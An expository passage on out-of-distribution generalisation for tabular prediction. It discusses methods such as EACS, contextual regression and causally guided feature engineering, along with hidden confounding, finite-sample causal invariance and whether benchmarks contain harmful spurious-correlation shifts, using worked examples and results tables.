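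In the hospital example, the laboratory result normally has a variance of 3 and age a variance of 1, so the difference is 2. More varied ages raise both variances equally, while noisier equipment raises only the laboratory result's. If average severity is unchanged, including the proxy starts to make predictions worse when the difference exceeds 4. The new hospital can check the difference before it knows how long any patient will stay.

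The method fails when different shifts look the same in the features. Suppose the variance of the laboratory result rises by 8 and nothing else in the features changes. Either the equipment has become noisier or patients now differ more in severity:

| Source of the extra variance | Age alone | Age and laboratory result |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory noise | 2 | 3.5 |
| Severity of illness | 10 | 3.5 |

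The unlabelled records have the same distribution in both cases, so no rule based on them can make the right choice both times, though an engineer who inspected the equipment could. EACS also needs some training domains where a shift has disrupted the proxy, or it can't learn when to drop the proxy.

Zuo and Wang tested EACS on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather measurements as features and each day as a domain. They also predicted the logarithm of individual income from 2018 census survey data, with each state (and Puerto Rico) as a domain. The table shows average squared error in domains not used for training. In the contextual regression, every coefficient can change with the domain's summary.

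| Method | Bicycle rentals | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | – |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual regression | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

On census income, EACS's error was only 0.4% lower than ordinary regression's, a small difference compared with the variation between groups of states. On bicycle rentals, its error was nearly 4% lower. Invariant causal prediction found no invariant set of weather features and always predicted a constant. Anchor regression gained nothing on the bicycle data because tuning on the training days selected γ = 1 every time.

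Contextual regression had the lowest error on both tasks, but it can fail badly in an unusual domain. When Zuo and Wang replaced its learned summary of each state with a fixed one, its average error on the census data rose to 1.18. This was mostly because of Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. Contextual regression's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for ordinary regression. EACS is safer because it can only choose or average predictors that already work reasonably well on the pooled data.

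In Zuo and Wang's simulations, contextual regression also had a lower error than EACS (1.81 against 2.11) when the training shifts were as strong as the test shifts. Adding eight irrelevant features raised contextual regression's error to 3.02, but EACS's only to 2.15.

### Hidden confounding

Severity is a *hidden confounder* in the hospital example, because it influences both an observed feature and the label. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that changes in hidden confounders explain why ordinary training on all features did so well in the study by Nastl and Hardt. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policies differ between states, the relation between income and food stamps can differ too, even if policy affects both in the same way everywhere.

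In their simulation, the label rises with a feature within each domain, but the domains where the feature is higher have lower labels overall. A regression on the pooled data wrongly predicts that the label falls as the feature rises. IRM, risk extrapolation and a method that minimises the worst domain's error had similar errors. Adding each domain's summary statistics, such as the feature's mean and quantiles, to the regression recovered the correct direction. Adding a proxy for the hidden confounder improved the predictions further.

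Reddy and colleagues use information theory to explain why proxies help. A good proxy makes the features more informative about the label within a domain. It also reduces how much knowing the domain would help predict the label once the features are known, so the relation between features and label becomes more stable.

They also conclude that, with a hidden confounder, models should maximise the information that features give about the label *within* each domain. The formula behind this advice doesn't hold in general. Suppose there are two equally common domains, 0 and 1, and a feature that equals the domain's number 60% of the time. The label is 1 when the feature and the domain number differ, and 0 when they match. Within each domain, the feature determines the label. But in the pooled data, the label is 1 in 40% of cases whatever the feature's value, so the feature alone doesn't help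 a model predict the label. Within-domain information is useful only if the model can identify the domain or has a proxy for it.

The experiments used tabular benchmark tasks and Nastl and Hardt's sorting of the features. The table shows average OOD accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
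| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Minimising the worst domain's error | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The strictly causal features gave the worst results with every method. For three of the five methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than all features, but these small differences mean little because the results are averages over five random choices of settings, without tuning. Adding plausible causes to the certain ones gave a large improvement, which fits the idea that the short list of certain causes leaves out too much.

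The evidence that hidden confounding is responsible is weaker. Reddy and colleagues found that the distribution of the features, the distribution of the label and the relation between them all differed across domains, but a change in the label's own mechanism could produce the same pattern. They also estimated how much information the domain adds about the label once the features are known. For seven of the eight tasks, their estimates were about 1.9 to 2.1, but this quantity can't be more than 1 bit for a yes-or-no label.

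### What a few labelled examples can settle

A few labelled examples from the new domain can help a team choose which features to use. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) calculated how much causal knowledge adds when such examples are available. They consider linear models with plentiful training data from the old domains and n labelled examples from the new one. Causal knowledge supplies a list of feature sets that might be invariant, and each set gives one candidate predictor, trained on the old data.

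Their example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms:

**Y = cause 1 + cause 2 + noise, each symptom = Y + its own noise.**

All noise terms have variance 1. In the new domain, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, while the other symptom's mechanism stays the same. The table gives the squared errors of three candidates in this domain.

| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and stable symptom | All features |
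|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 1.22 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |

Both candidates without the shifted symptom are invariant, so their errors don't change with t. The error with all features is 1/3 + t²/9, which stays below 0.5 until t reaches about 1.22. Using only the causes is never the best of the three, even though the data include every cause, because the stable symptom carries some information about the noise in Y.

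#### How different the candidates must be

Let the *margin* Δ be the difference in new-domain error between a candidate and the best one. Kostin and colleagues prove that their procedure can take advantage of the best candidate if the margins are larger than about

**log(number of candidates) / n.**

With 16 candidates and 100 labelled examples, this margin is about 0.03, ignoring constant factors. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled examples can require a margin of about √(log(16)/100), or 0.17. The theorem also requires that the best candidate is good, that the old data are plentiful, and that n is somewhat larger than the number of features.

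Their procedure works as follows:

1. Split the labelled examples from the new domain into two halves, and train a new model on the first half alone.
2. Discard candidates whose predictions are too far from that model's. If none remain, use the new model.
3. Combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that fits the second half well, and discard those too far from the average.
4. Repeat step 3 until no more candidates drop out, and use the final average. If a round would discard every candidate, use the one closest to the average.

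If all the candidates on the list are bad, the second step still gives a result about as good as ignoring the old data. If the list contains a very good candidate, the procedure can need far fewer examples from the new domain than ordinary regression does. Ordinary regression on the new domain needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε to bring the error within ε of the best possible, where d is the number of features. With large enough margins, the procedure needs a number roughly proportional to d, however small ε is.

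For two candidates, Kostin and colleagues also prove that if the margin is smaller than some constant divided by n, every algorithm has a fixed chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8, even with unlimited data from the old domains. Whether the logarithm is necessary for longer lists of candidates is still an open question.

This limit is less serious because the candidates tend to be hard to tell apart when choosing the wrong one adds little error. In the cancer example, the better invariant candidate and the all-features candidate are nearly tied when t is 1.2. Distinguishing them would take about 150 labelled examples, but the wrong choice would add less than 0.01 to the error. At t = 3, the wrong choice would add 0.83, and a handful of labelled examples can reveal it. In simulations with only four labelled examples, the procedure did well for small and large shifts but had trouble with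 medium ones. With eight examples, it had much less trouble.

They also tried the procedure on real gene-expression data, predicting the activity of one gene from nine others. Tests for invariance rejected every feature set, probably because many unmeasured variables affect these genes, so the researchers gave the procedure all 512 possible sets. This experiment tests the selection procedure but provides little evidence about the value of causal knowledge.

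### Whether benchmarks contain harmful shifts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) explain the success of ordinary training differently in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes misleading features harmful, so a model gains nothing by ignoring them.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the danger. Many of the patients in one dataset already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to detect the tube. Such a model would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. But if most patients with collapsed lungs at the test hospital also had tubes, the model would score well there, and a benchmark built from the two hospitals would make it look robust.

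#### The condition

According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a dataset is a reliable test if the non-causal correlations reverse in the new domain or become weak enough relative to the noise. To calculate how weak, suppose two classes are equally common, and an invariant feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with variance 1. A misleading feature has the same distribution in training, but its class averages are c and −c in the new domain. Within each class, the two features are independent.

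| c in the new domain | Both features | Invariant feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 92% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 84% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50% | 84% |

The misleading feature can still improve predictions after its correlation with the label falls by half. On a benchmark where it weakens only that much, ordinary training would outperform methods that use only invariant features, even though the correlation is clearly unstable.

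The table also suggests why Salaudeen and colleagues distrust benchmarks with "accuracy on the line", where models that do better in the old domain also do better in the new one. If c is zero or negative, moving a model's weight on the misleading feature from zero towards its best training value raises accuracy in the old domain and lowers it in the new one. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that the positive relationship between the two accuracies disappears whenever a shift meets their condition.

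#### Which datasets pass

Salaudeen and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most fail the test because they still have accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern, with nearly perfect lines, for ImageNet-V2 and satellite images. The digits with reversed colours pass easily, but they are artificial. The tumour patches may be a natural example of a dataset that passes, since models with similar accuracy at familiar hospitals had very different accuracy at the new one. Salaudeen and colleagues also found misleading correlations in CivilComments, a collection of comments from news sites.

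*Spawrious* (2023), which introduced another benchmark, made a similar complaint earlier. It pointed out that the satellite images don't reverse the correlations in their training data, and that Waterbirds and CelebA contain misleading correlations but no new test domains. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest finding better benchmarks by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that suddenly change how features relate to outcomes. They also advise against averaging results over many datasets, because a large failure on one can disappear in the average.

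#### Replies

Sceptics can object that this requirement nearly decides the result in advance. If researchers keep only the datasets where misleading correlations reverse or nearly vanish, models that ignore those correlations will look better. WILDS contains shifts that arise in real applications. If few of them make misleading features harmful, the shifts that do may be uncommon in practice, and ordinary training would be a sensible default. The chest tube example shows that exceptions can be serious, but it doesn't show how common they are.

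A harmful shift may affect only some of the examples in a test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of popular benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse. They found such groups, sometimes comprising more than half of the test set. A search like this can pick out examples that the better models got wrong by chance, so finding a group is weak evidence by itself. The finding is more convincing because the examples in a group had a recognisable meaning in common.

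Accuracy on the line is also an imperfect test of a dataset. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) varied the share of wrong labels in the training data for coloured digits. Accuracy in the old and new domains rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, higher accuracy in the old domain went with lower accuracy in the new one. Stopping training before the networks had memorised the wrong labels made the two accuracies rise together again. The relationship therefore depends on label quality and training time as well as on the shift, so a missing line doesn't prove that a benchmark contains harmful misleading features.

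Existing methods might do poorly even on better benchmarks. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial misleading correlations to medical data and reversed them at test time. Specialised methods beat ERM significantly only when the correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model trained without it.

### Causal structure as a preference

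Some recent methods use causal ideas to guide the choice of features without banning the non-causal ones. Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, apply this to *feature engineering*, which builds new features out of existing ones, for example by dividing debt by income. The program first estimates a causal graph and sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Three learning agents then choose a group of features, an operation and, if needed, a second group to combine with the first. The reward for a new feature is based on

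**change in validation score × (1 + α · causal score),**

where the causal score is higher when the program uses direct causes and α sets the strength of the preference. Suppose two new features each improve the validation score by 0.02, and α is 0.5. One with a causal score of 0.8 earns 0.028, and one with a score of 0 earns 0.020. A non-causal feature can therefore still win if it improves predictions enough.

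CAFE significantly outperformed the strongest competing method on 14 of 15 benchmark datasets. Under both artificial and natural shifts, its performance dropped less than that of a similar program without causal guidance. In the best case, its drop was a quarter as large.

A smaller drop in performance doesn't necessarily mean better predictions in the new domain, as with the shift gap that Gardner and colleagues measured. CAFE also builds new features, which could make a model more robust even if they have nothing to do with causes. Its main analysis assumes no hidden confounders, although treating the graph as a preference should reduce the harm from errors in it.

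*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) searches for feature sets with a low average loss and little variance in loss across the training domains. It reports better OOD predictions than competing methods on both simulated and real tabular data. The criterion resembles risk extrapolation's, but it is used to select features. It doesn't test whether a feature causes the outcome, so the selected set can include a reliable proxy.

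These results are the best recent support for causal ideas on real tabular shifts. They don't contradict Nastl and Hardt, whose causal models used only causal features.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Missing causes and harmless benchmarks could both explain why models with all features beat models with only causal ones, and both could apply to the same dataset. But the two explanations make different predictions, as the hospital-stay and skin-cancer examples illustrate. The hospital data lack a cause whose distribution changes. The cancer data include every cause, but when t is small, the shift is too mild to make the symptoms misleading.

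| Observation | Missing cause that shifts | Complete causes, harmless shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average label for given values of the causal features | Changes between domains | Stays the same |
| Error of the causal model in the new domain | Rises (from 2 to 6 when average severity rises by 2) | Stays at 1 |
| Lead of all features after someone measures the missing causes | Disappears | No missing causes to measure, so the lead remains |

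The first row is the easiest to check. Researchers with labels from both domains can test whether the outcome is equally common in both domains among people with the same values of the causal features. Comparing overall accuracy is less informative, because the new domain may contain more cases that are hard to predict.

Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that the causal models were missing some of the label's causes. If the benchmarks had merely lacked harmful shifts, these models should have been less accurate but stable. Instead, their accuracy fell significantly more than that of the models with all features in 7 of 16 tasks. But a change in how the label depends on its causes, such as a state changing its rules on who may receive food stamps, would have the same effect.

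Measuring the suspected cause can distinguish these possibilities. If the hospital starts to record severity, a model that uses age and severity predicts the length of stay with an error of 1 in every row of the earlier table, and adding the laboratory result does not reduce that error. If the relation of age and severity to length of stay still changes between hospitals, either another cause is missing or the hospitals discharge similar patients at different times.

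A shift that disrupts the non-causal features, such as a change in how hospitals record test results, would not show which of the two explanations is correct, because models that use all features could lose their advantage under either one. Studying many such changes would show how often harmful shifts occur in practice, which is what sceptics and advocates of new benchmarks disagree about.
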